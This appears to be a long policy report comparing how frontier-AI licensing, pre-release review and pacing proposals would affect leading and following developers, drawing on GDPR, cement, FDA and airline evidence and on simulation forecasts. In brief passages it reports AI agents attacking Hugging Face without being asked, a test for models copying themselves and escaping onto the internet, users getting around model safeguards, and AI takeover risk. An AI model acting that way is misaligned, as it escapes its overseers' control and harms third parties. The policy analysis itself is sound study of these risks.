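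Their result is strong evidence against blaming federal rules for the general decline, but it doesn't contradict Ryan's. A count of restrictions gives the same weight to a cheap form and an expensive certification, and it leaves out state laws. An average over many industries can also hide a large effect in one of them. Cement had an unusual combination of few competitors, high entry costs and a requirement that applied only to new plants.

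### How far the findings apply to frontier AI

The most alarming GDPR results are a poor guide to the effects of the American frontier AI laws. GDPR applied to lone developers with one app as well as to Google, while the state laws exempt small firms from their heavier duties. GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which many apps depended on for revenue. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising said their income had fallen. Having to publish a safety framework does not deprive AI developers of anything comparable.

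The cement study is a closer match to frontier AI, because entry there was also very expensive, but compliance adds much less to the cost of entering frontier AI. A rule would have to cost $66 million to raise the cost of a $300 million training programme by 22%. At Rinehart's highest estimate, $420,000, New York's law would add 0.14%. If the true cost were eight times the estimate, the largest discrepancy in Ryan's case, the law would add about 1%.

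The French threshold is a better model for these laws than GDPR. But the French burden grows with every worker a firm employs, while a reporting duty stays much the same as revenue rises, so an AI company has less reason to stay small than a French firm does. Trebbi and colleagues' results also support the expectation that companies just above the $500 million line would bear the heaviest relative burden.

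Three changes would make the GDPR and cement results more relevant:

- Lawmakers could extend strict duties to everyone who adapts or uses AI models. Many of these businesses spend little on training, so compliance would be a much larger part of their costs.
- They could demand an expensive approval from new developers while letting existing ones continue, as the Clean Air Act amendments did with cement plants. Medicine offers more evidence on approval before sale.
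- They could make customers responsible for the models they buy. A bank that feared a fine might then drop a small supplier and keep OpenAI or Google, much as websites kept Google's advertising platform. The small supplier would lose business even if its own compliance cost nothing.

This research is much less useful for understanding the contest between leaders and followers. It measures entry, investment and market share, but not how far one firm's technology is ahead of another's. Ryan treats all cement as the same product, so no plant in the model has a technical lead to lose. Google gained market share relative to smaller vendors after GDPR, but GDPR did not single out the company with the best technology or delay its next product, as a compute cap or waiting period might do to an AI leader.

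## Licensing and approval before release: AI proposals and the record in medicine

Getting a licence takes time, and a leader that is about three months ahead has little to spare. The best evidence on how approval before release affects pioneers and latecomers comes from medicine, where American officials have decided for decades which drugs and devices may be sold.

### Who would need permission, and from whom

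OpenAI, Anthropic and the Trump administration have each put forward some kind of official review for frontier models.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, June 2026 | White House, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those above a certain level of capability | Those that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | American developers of the most capable closed models, if they take part |
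| Authority | A new federal agency | A federal agency, possibly only through a court | The Treasury and two security agencies |
| Subject of the tests | Dangerous abilities, such as self-copying | Biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, automated research | Cyberattack |
| Before release | Developer needs a licence | Developer needs no permission | Government gets access for up to 30 days |

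OpenAI called for licensing of powerful frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS. In May of that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to take the licence away. Altman suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and wanted independent experts to check that developers complied. He set no deadline for the agency's decisions. Because the licence would cover the whole effort, officials could have stopped a leader from training its next model, which a review just before release cannot do.

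By June 2026 OpenAI wanted a weaker rule. Under the plan it published that month, an outside evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block a release.

In the essay that accompanied Anthropic's plan, Amodei compares the proposed regime to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. The detailed text, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is milder than the comparison suggests. Under the framework, a developer tests its own model, publishes a summary of the results when it releases the model, and publishes a report on its overall risks every six months. An independent evaluator examines the developer's models and latest risk report. The framework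 does not require the evaluator to finish before a release, so a developer could start selling a new model on the day it publishes its own test results.

The agency could step in if the developer failed to publish the required documents, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if either of them found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixes the problem, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers several ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to sue for each remedy or barring it from acting on its own risk assessment.

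The plan therefore normally causes no delay, but there is no limit on how long a delay could last. A ban on further releases would hurt a leader most, because its rivals could carry on while it was barred from releasing the model that would have kept it ahead. The plan also covers laboratories with billions from investors but little revenue, which the American state laws mostly exempt. Amodei's later pacing proposals would slow the development of models as well as their release.

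### The voluntary review in Washington

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding security flaws in software. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also set the score above which a model is subject to review. Companies may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for those 30 days in their release schedules.

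The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. But ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because users had reportedly found a way around their safeguards. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to take both models offline entirely for more than two weeks. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration cleared it for a broad launch 12 days later.

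These dates come from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the review is "voluntary" in name only. That description fits the position of OpenAI and Anthropic better than that of followers, since a company that has watched a rival lose its best product for two weeks will think hard before refusing a request. According to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, three people familiar with the policy said it would focus on top products from American developers and would not apply to open-weight models.

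The administration finished the framework on August 1 but kept it secret. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished in mid-October. According to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the White House had shown it to selected companies, and smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from those meetings. More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

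If the exemption for open-weight models holds, the secrecy does their developers little harm for now. It is a bigger problem for a closed developer approaching the threshold, which cannot find out what the test measures or how to prepare. Its largest rivals have had practice with federal testing. CSIS lists five companies that have agreed to let a federal testing centre examine their models before release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

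In the earlier example of a delayed Claude Fable 5.1, a 30-day review would have cut the lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro from 64 days to 34. The real loss could be much smaller, since a company can start the review while still preparing the launch. Raschka's comparison counts from the day a model first became available, so it would not include the two weeks that Fable 5 spent offline, though Anthropic's customers would have noticed them.

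### Queues, precedents and the cost of going first

Approval can favour incumbents because qualified evaluators are scarce. Suppose that only two teams can test frontier models and that each test takes 20 days. If six developers apply on the same day, the last two wait 40 days for testing to start and 60 days for a result. A company with a large budget can book a team months ahead, leaving small companies to take whatever slots remain.

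AI companies are already competing for evaluators. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not exist yet. It suggests that governments help pay for one, and that an agency rate the evaluators and assign the best of them to developers at random. Random assignment would also make it harder for a rich developer to seek out the most lenient evaluator.

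Precedent can help incumbents too. If the first approved model is closed and its developer monitors every user's requests, officials may come to treat such monitoring as a normal part of a safe product. A follower with a different design would then have to persuade them that its safeguards are as good.

The first applicant has to wait while officials work out what to measure and what score is good enough. Suppose a follower is 90 days behind the leader. If officials need 60 days to review the leader's model but only 20 days to review a similar model later, the follower ends up 50 days behind. If instead each review takes 20 days but the follower also waits 40 days in a queue, it ends up 130 days behind. The same law could produce either result, depending on how many evaluators there are and how settled their methods are.

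American drug law compensates the first applicant. For five years after a new drug is approved, or 12 years for a biological medicine, competitors generally cannot use the shorter application that relies on the first applicant's research. That application can cost a few million dollars, while the original research may have cost more than a billion. None of the AI proposals offers the leader anything similar.

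Approval may also help an unknown company win customers. A bank that has never heard of a start-up might buy its model if the model has passed the same official test as OpenAI's. New entrants benefit most from this, provided they can afford to operate until they are approved.

### Drugs: later entrants wait longer

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and colleagues tested whether the FDA treats the first drugs for a disease better than later ones. Their study, *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), covers 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA eventually approved.

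Later entrants waited longer for approval throughout the period. The study measures order of entry on a logarithmic scale, so moving from first to second counts as much as moving from second to fourth. An increase of one standard deviation on this scale, a typical difference between drugs, was associated with 3.6 more months of review. The study's theoretical model predicts longer reviews for later entrants even when the later drug is better than those already on sale.

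Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues favour an explanation of this pattern they call consumer co-optation. Patients with no treatment press the regulator to approve the first one quickly, and once they have it, there is less urgency about the next. A regulator that wanted only to serve patients could therefore protect early entrants without intending to. The pattern also resembles regulatory capture, in which early firms use their influence to keep others waiting, but they doubt that explanation because the size of the effect depended on the disease and hardly at all on the firm.

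A shortage of reviewers doesn't seem to explain later entrants' disadvantage either. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more staff, but the disadvantage did not change. It had grown after 1962, when Congress began to require proof that drugs work. The study leaves out applicants that gave up or never won approval, so it can't show whether latecomers also failed more often.

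### Devices: the pioneer waits longest

Medical devices show the opposite pattern. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind spends 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the devices that follow it. That implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for a follower. By a rough calculation, the delay costs the pioneer at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

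Stern found that approval times for medical devices had little to do with how novel the technology was, but fell when the FDA published objective guidelines for that type of device. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a study of software that counts as a medical device, distinguishes between uncertainty about how a product works in the body and uncertainty about what evidence the application should contain. Stern's evidence suggests that pioneers are held back mainly by the second kind, which an agency can remove by specifying the evidence it requires.

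Drugs may escape this problem because they are fairly uniform and have been regulated for decades, as Stern argues in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. Devices vary much more, so reviewers' experience with one kind helps them less with the next.

Frontier AI currently looks more like medical devices than drugs. The first drug had an advantage because patients had no alternative, whereas a business that wants a better model can usually keep using one that is a few months old. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also said in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. Until officials publish their standards, a leader should therefore expect to wait longer for approval than its followers. This complicates the charge that secrecy in Washington favours incumbents. The secrecy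 may well favour large companies over small ones, but Stern's results suggest that it also slows whichever company first reaches a new level of capability.

The same delay matters more in AI because leads are so short. According to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, the device pioneer's delay uses up 16% to 21% of the time it can expect to have the market to itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier in early December, and 16% to 21% of that is 15 to 20 days. A review that delayed only the leader by 30 days would use up about a third of that lead.

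### Small firms in medicine

The evidence on small firms is less divided. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that FDA regulation sharply reduced the research productivity of small drug firms. Large firms also became somewhat less productive, but the sales they gained from weaker competition more than made up for it. Hviid and Olczak's theory allows for this outcome.

Small medical device firms seem to respond by letting others go first. Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. If half of the followers were short of money, 24% to 38% of the pioneers would be. A small firm that follows avoids the longest reviews but gives up the chance to have a new market to itself.

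In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its requirements for some established types of device but not others, which gives a better comparison than most studies of regulation have. More firms entered the markets for the deregulated devices, and procedures that used them became cheaper. The number and quality of new inventions rose, most of all among small firms and firms with little experience of regulation. This suggests that experience with a regulator is itself an advantage, one that today's AI leaders are already building up.

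Short reviews may hurt small firms. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a regulator that can veto a product and a firm that knows more about the product. The firm can run public tests before it applies, and tests cost large firms less. When testing is short, the regulator more often approves bad products from large firms and rejects good ones from small firms. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. A 30-day review of an AI model looks short by the standards of medicine, so a careful small developer might have more to fear from a wrong refusal than from a long wait. This possibility is theoretical, and nobody can yet check it for AI.

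### Airline routes: permission to compete

American airline regulation is the extreme case of licensing. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between which cities and what they could charge. Airlines already flying in 1938 received their licences almost automatically. A newcomer had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing airlines could argue at the hearing that it did not.

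Stigler noted in 1971 that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline, meaning a carrier on the main routes, since its creation. Breyer (1982), in *Regulation and Its Reform*, counted 79 applications between 1950 and 1974 to enter scheduled domestic service, none of which the board granted. The board licensed some small regional carriers after the Second World War but kept them mostly off the main routes. Congress ended these controls with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978.

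The board's test, whether the market needed another airline, explains much of this record. The FAA handled aircraft safety separately from 1958. An airline with safe planes could still lose its case because its rivals would lose passengers. Amodei's comparison is with the FAA, and Anthropic's framework would forbid the agency to favour or burden a developer on grounds unrelated to its models' abilities and test results. An AI agency that followed this rule could be slow or expensive, but it could not legally refuse a safe model on the ground that the market had enough of them.

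The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use a secret approval process to hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Officials would then decide which company leads, regardless of how the rule affects large and small firms in general. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but companies would have trouble proving it because they have no published standard to point to.

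### Models that nobody can recall

Approval affects developers of open-weight models differently because they cannot withdraw a model once they have published its weights. Thousands of people may then hold copies that neither the developer nor a court can switch off. By contrast, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 when the government objected and then restored access gradually, and OpenAI tried GPT-5.6 on a small group before opening it to everyone.

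A sensible regulator would therefore demand more evidence before approving an open-weight release. Suppose a hidden flaw would cause $10 million of damage a week. If a closed developer withdraws its model after two weeks, the damage is $20 million. If an open-weight model stays in use for two years, the damage is about $1 billion. A regulator that tolerates an expected loss of $1 million could approve the closed model if the chance of such a flaw is at most 5%, but the open one only if the chance is below 0.1%. Showing that a risk is fifty times smaller takes longer and costs more, even if the two models are equally capable.

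If a closed developer adds filters, checks who its users are and blocks suspicious requests, the evaluator can count these as safeguards. Users of an open-weight model can run it without filters and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, so a fair test has to measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed. That test is much harder to pass.

Two things reduce the difference. Open-weight models are mostly followers, so similar abilities have already been available in closed models for some months, and banks or software companies have had that time to prepare. The damage from a flaw may also shrink as users move to newer models. Neither helps much with a danger that needs only one determined user, such as a biological weapon, if earlier closed models refused to help with it.

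The proposals treat open-weight models very differently. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill text from July, counts making a model available for copying or modification as deploying it, which would include publishing its weights. Anthropic's framework doesn't mention open-weight models. Its rules would cover a large company that published weights, but restricting a model already in use would be nearly useless once its weights were public. The White House reportedly exempts open-weight models. That spares the developers for whom approval would be most expensive, but it leaves irreversible releases unreviewed. It also gives a follower a reason to publish its weights, since a closed model with the same abilities might have to wait for approval.

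### Would a licence cover only a few companies?

Supporters answer the charge of regulatory capture by pointing out that approval would apply to few developers. Anthropic says its rules should apply "only" to developers above its compute threshold that also pass its revenue or spending test. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would not deal with the agency at all, so approval delays and fees could not drive it out of the market. This answers Thomas's findings well, because the small drug firms in that study needed approval for every new drug, however little they earned.

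This answer is weaker for a company about to cross the threshold. In the American states, the company would have to write documents that cost perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. Under Anthropic's plan, it would also have to find an evaluator, which its established rivals would already have, and it would risk a ban on further releases if the evaluation fell short. Rogers's evidence suggests that approval holds back inexperienced firms most. The agency could reduce this disadvantage by publishing its standards well in advance, or through shared or subsidised testing.

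Covering only a few companies does not answer the other complaint, that approval helps China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned after the GPT-5.6 episode that limits on releases could slow American companies and give Chinese rivals a victory, both in developing models and in selling them abroad. Narrower coverage puts more of the delay on the leading American companies. As with the state laws, an American agency would have little power to delay Chinese developers' releases in China.

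How much a leader loses depends mainly on how long the review takes, and the plans differ widely on that. Anthropic's plan would normally cause no delay, because a developer could release first and answer to the agency afterwards. The White House review could use up as much as a third of the lead over the best Chinese open-weight model with each new release, if the leader could not make its other preparations during the review. A 21-month review, the length implied for an ordinary follow-on medical device, would last about seven times as long as the lead.

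## Simulations and estimates: what a slowdown does to the lead

Official reviews in Washington can delay a finished model by up to a month. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would instead slow the research behind the models, in one case by about a year. No government has yet imposed such a slowdown, so most figures for its effects are forecasts. The few relevant observations concern the gaps between released models, a delay Anthropic announced, and some setbacks at OpenAI.

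### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

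The September essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

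The November essay outlines a law with five elements. Three are risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the fourth would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. The fifth is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen. During that time, nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A developer that made many small improvements might argue that none was significant enough to trigger the waiting period.

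Anthropic has taken two steps of its own: its 14-day waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend.

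### A cap on research compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen propose limiting compute instead. A company would log what its chips do, work out what share of that improves capabilities, and publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. The company would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work, which would make mislabelling riskier.

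Once the shares are public, the company reduces the share that goes to capabilities. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with a made-up company:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The plan is aimed at frontier companies, and an appendix covers how to restrict pacing to them. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the figures in the safety frameworks that California requires. Only large frontier developers must publish these frameworks, so neither start-ups nor well-funded laboratories with little revenue would have a new duty at this stage. Later, companies would report the figures where misreporting carries heavier penalties, such as in their financial disclosures.

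The cap depends on a definition of capabilities work that companies cannot easily get around. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but it would leave no room for safety research or serving customers.

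Dean and Larsen admit that their basic auditing method would not withstand determined cheating, but they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap could use 21% of its compute on capabilities, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

### How long the forecast delays are

The AI Futures Project bases its estimates for the waiting periods and the training delay on a simulation of how progress changes as AI takes over more of AI research. The forecasters run it with and without a rule and compare when AI reaches certain milestones. They choose the parameters by judgement, and they disagree with one another; in August, their median dates for AI that fully automates software engineering ranged from 2027 to 2030.

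*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives forecasts for the proposals in Amodei's November essay. The table also includes the estimate for a 15% cap on capabilities research.

| Measure | Forecast delay |
|---|---|
| 15% cap from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
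| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The intelligence explosion is a period when AIs doing AI research sharply accelerate progress. The figures for the waiting periods and the training delay are medians, and Lifland warns that the distributions behind the 60- to 90-day forecasts are wide. Those forecasts assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. If companies could exempt small updates, the delay would be shorter.

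Waiting periods cause a fairly short delay because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But the effect accumulates, since each generation of models arrives later and then helps build the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about two days per day of waiting, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days, or 2.6 days per day of waiting. These results agree fairly well with Lifland's, but they come from the same simulation, so they are not independent confirmation.

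The estimate for the cap is rougher. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their plan. A simple calculation at least makes a year plausible. Cutting capabilities research from 66% of compute to 15% divides its compute by 4.4. If a company's total compute quadruples every year, the cap returns its research compute to its level 13 months earlier. The research itself would be set back less than that, because the company would keep everything it had learned since then.

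Another way to estimate the effect of a cap is to ask how much compute contributes to research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Dividing research compute by 4.4 then cuts the speed of progress to about 51% of its previous rate, if the amount of labour stays the same. But AI workers also run on compute. If AI did all the work and the cap reduced AI labour in the same proportion, the speed would fall to 23%. The same cap therefore slows progress more as AI does more of the research.

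A waiting period also slows research more as AI does more of it, because the wait doesn't hold back human researchers. People who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid should therefore expect the rule to slow research only a little. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research, but Tadepalli argues that the true share is below 50%, because Anthropic would also have given its researchers more compute as AI made them more productive. If Tadepalli is right, a cap on compute would slow research more than METR's estimate suggests, and a waiting period would slow it less.

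*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. If task length doubles every six months at full speed, it grows sixteenfold in two years, but only fourfold at half speed. Like some other economic models of AI progress, this one leaves out an intelligence explosion, in which better software alone could set off runaway progress. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, by contrast, AI's growing contribution to research is the main reason for slowing down.

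A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period slows it most once AI does much of the research. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and prefer combining the two if that is politically feasible.

### Why six weeks may mean three days

Anthropic's training delay lasts at least 42 days, but it is forecast to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's researchers keep working in the meantime. They can improve their methods and then train a better model in January than they would have in November. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect, but even twice the estimated delay would be less than a week.

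Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls these unused improvements a "software overhang" and points out that China could steal them. A follower with the stolen methods and enough chips could then start training before the leader did. A rule that only delays training may therefore give a follower a chance to overtake without delaying dangerous models much.

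The length of the delay to Anthropic's next release matters more for its place among American companies than the two or three days do. If the model comes out six weeks late and a rival is three months behind, the rival closes almost half the gap, at least until Anthropic releases a model that benefits from the extra research. Nobody can observe the effect yet because the delay is still under way.

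If Anthropic alone adopts a 14-day wait, its rivals can still reach the same milestones on their original schedules. If Anthropic releases the new model during the 14 days, rivals might use it in their own research before Anthropic does. Lifland notes that auditors of a waiting period would have to check that a company was not using other companies' models in place of its own. That requires the rule to cover every developer.

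### The argument from compute

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, assumes there are good safety reasons for pacing AI development and asks whether the United States could do so without losing its lead. Parrack estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that would remain if research slowed.

The ratio changes here because the comparison is now between individual laboratories, not countries. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast. The formula Tadepalli uses gives about 1.8 times if both laboratories have the same amount of labour. As AI workers replace human ones, the speed advantage could grow towards 3.5 times.

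Suppose the American laboratory has 350 units of compute and the Chinese laboratory has 100, 50 of which it uses for research. The American laboratory can match that research speed with 50 units of its own. If it uses 100, its research is about 1.4 times as fast by Parrack's ratio, and it still has 250 units for customers and safety. On this view, the leader can slow down a great deal and still do research at least as fast as its follower.

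Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers. The ratio could rise to 17 if both countries used the same amount of compute for research. For example, if China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left for everything else and China has 0.5. If three American companies each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 15.

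Slowing down may also prevent setbacks. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might therefore lose little or no time overall. Although the setbacks were observed, Parrack is guessing that a slower OpenAI would have avoided them.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. The first is that China might pool its compute while American companies remain rivals. If the leading American company has a fifth of its country's compute, and that fifth is 1.8 times China's total, pooling would reduce its compute advantage from 3.5 times to 1.8 times and its research speed advantage from 1.9 times to about 1.35 times. A leader using less than its full research capacity could easily lose that advantage.

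Export controls might also fail. If the Chinese laboratory tripled its compute while the American one added none, the edge would fall to about 1.2 and the advantage in research speed to 8%. The American laboratory would probably keep growing, but the example shows how much Parrack's argument depends on restricting China's access to chips. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that he supports three bills meant to restrain China.

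Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident if it didn't know how close China was and sped up too late. Comparisons of released models don't cover the ones laboratories keep private. A laboratory three months behind could draw level in a little over three months if its research were 1.9 times as fast as its rival's. But that ratio assumes equally capable models. If China's models were better at research by then, the American laboratory would take longer to catch up, or might never do so.

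### What distillation does to the lead

A leader that slows down loses less of its lead if its followers depend on its work. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China in capability. But it thought China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. That implies that Chinese developers would advance at one third to two thirds of their current speed without new American work to learn from.

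A simple calculation shows how long a delay the leader can afford. Suppose both sides currently advance at the same speed, and let *a* be the share of the follower's progress that comes from its own work. If the leader loses a month of progress, the follower also loses (1 − *a*) of a month, so the lead shrinks by only *a*:

longest delay before the follower draws level = lead in months ÷ *a*

| Lead | All the follower's progress is its own | Half is its own |
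|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |

A three-month lead is close to the 93 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed in early December. A six-month lead is the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and a twelve-month lead is the top of Amodei's. If half of Chinese developers' progress came from their own work, a 15% cap that caused a year's delay would use up all of a six-month lead. With a three-month lead, China would pull ahead well before the year was over.

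Some observations suggest that a follower's own research may account for about half of its progress. If American research is 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, a Chinese laboratory working alone would advance at 53% of the American speed, and the gap would keep growing. But the gap has not grown. At release, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were each closer behind the best proprietary models than DeepSeek-R1 had been. To keep up, Chinese developers would have needed to get about 47% of their progress from elsewhere, most likely from American models and algorithms. However, Parrack's ratio of 1.9 is an estimate, and more efficient Chinese research could also explain why the gap has not grown.

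The formula also assumes that the leader's slowdown affects followers immediately. In practice, followers can keep distilling models that are already public until they have learned what they can from them. A developer that has just begun to distil Claude Fable 5.2 would hardly be affected during the first few months of an American slowdown. The protection is therefore weakest in a short slowdown and strongest once followers have nearly caught up.

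Pacing rules could also make distillation easier. A compute cap moves chips from research to customers, so more people can use the leader's best model, including those who want to train a rival model on its answers. A waiting period encourages the leader to sell a model before using it in its own research. The AI Futures Project likes this because society can see what a model does before the company relies on it, but competitors may be able to start distilling the model while the leader waits. Better protection against distillation would reduce these risks, but followers would then do more of their own research, so a later American slowdown would affect them less.

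The calculation no longer holds if progress suddenly accelerates. A month's lead then means a much larger difference in capability, and the first developer to automate its research might move far ahead of everyone else. Even a short delay at that stage could decide who stays ahead, although the AI Futures Project thinks this is also when slowing down would improve safety the most.

### Stolen weights

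Theft can remove a lead in capability much faster than distillation can, because a developer that steals the weights of the leader's best model can run it without training it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" while such theft remains possible, and says that frontier laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a foreign state. With the overhang Lifland describes, thieves could also take better methods.

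The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down could increase the lead. If a leader racing at full speed reaches superhuman AI in 12 months and China immediately steals the weights, the lead is zero. If the leader instead takes 18 months and finishes securing its computers in month 15, and China reaches the same level on its own in month 22, the lead is four months. This result depends on the leader using the extra time for security. If it finished that work only in month 19, China could still steal the model, and the slowdown would not have increased the lead.

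Stealing a model doesn't eliminate a lead in compute. If both countries have the same model but the United States has nine times the chips, it can run about nine times as many copies and do more research with them. But more copies may not help if a smaller number is enough to do catastrophic damage.

### Why a long slowdown needs China

Parrack and the AI Futures Project agree that the United States has room for some pacing, but differ mainly on how long it should last. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two but puts the lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. By the formula above, a 12-month lead allows two years only if half of Chinese progress depends on American work. At that level of dependence, a 6-month lead allows only one year. Amodei's plan therefore relies on export controls, better security or China's cooperation to make up the difference.

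Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so the United States probably needs an international agreement. Lifland would stop AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. An American slowdown alone would improve safety only to a limited extent. In an example the AI Futures Project gave in August, a slowdown that kept the United States ahead lowered the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%.

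The disagreement with Parrack is partly about how hard it is to make AI safe. The compute advantage may give the United States enough time if a year of research is enough, but if the work takes ten years, the advantage would have to outlast Chinese chipmaking and possible changes in export policy over that period. Neither side has evidence that settles how long the work will take, and the history of open-weight models covers only about two years.

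### Safety work without a slowdown

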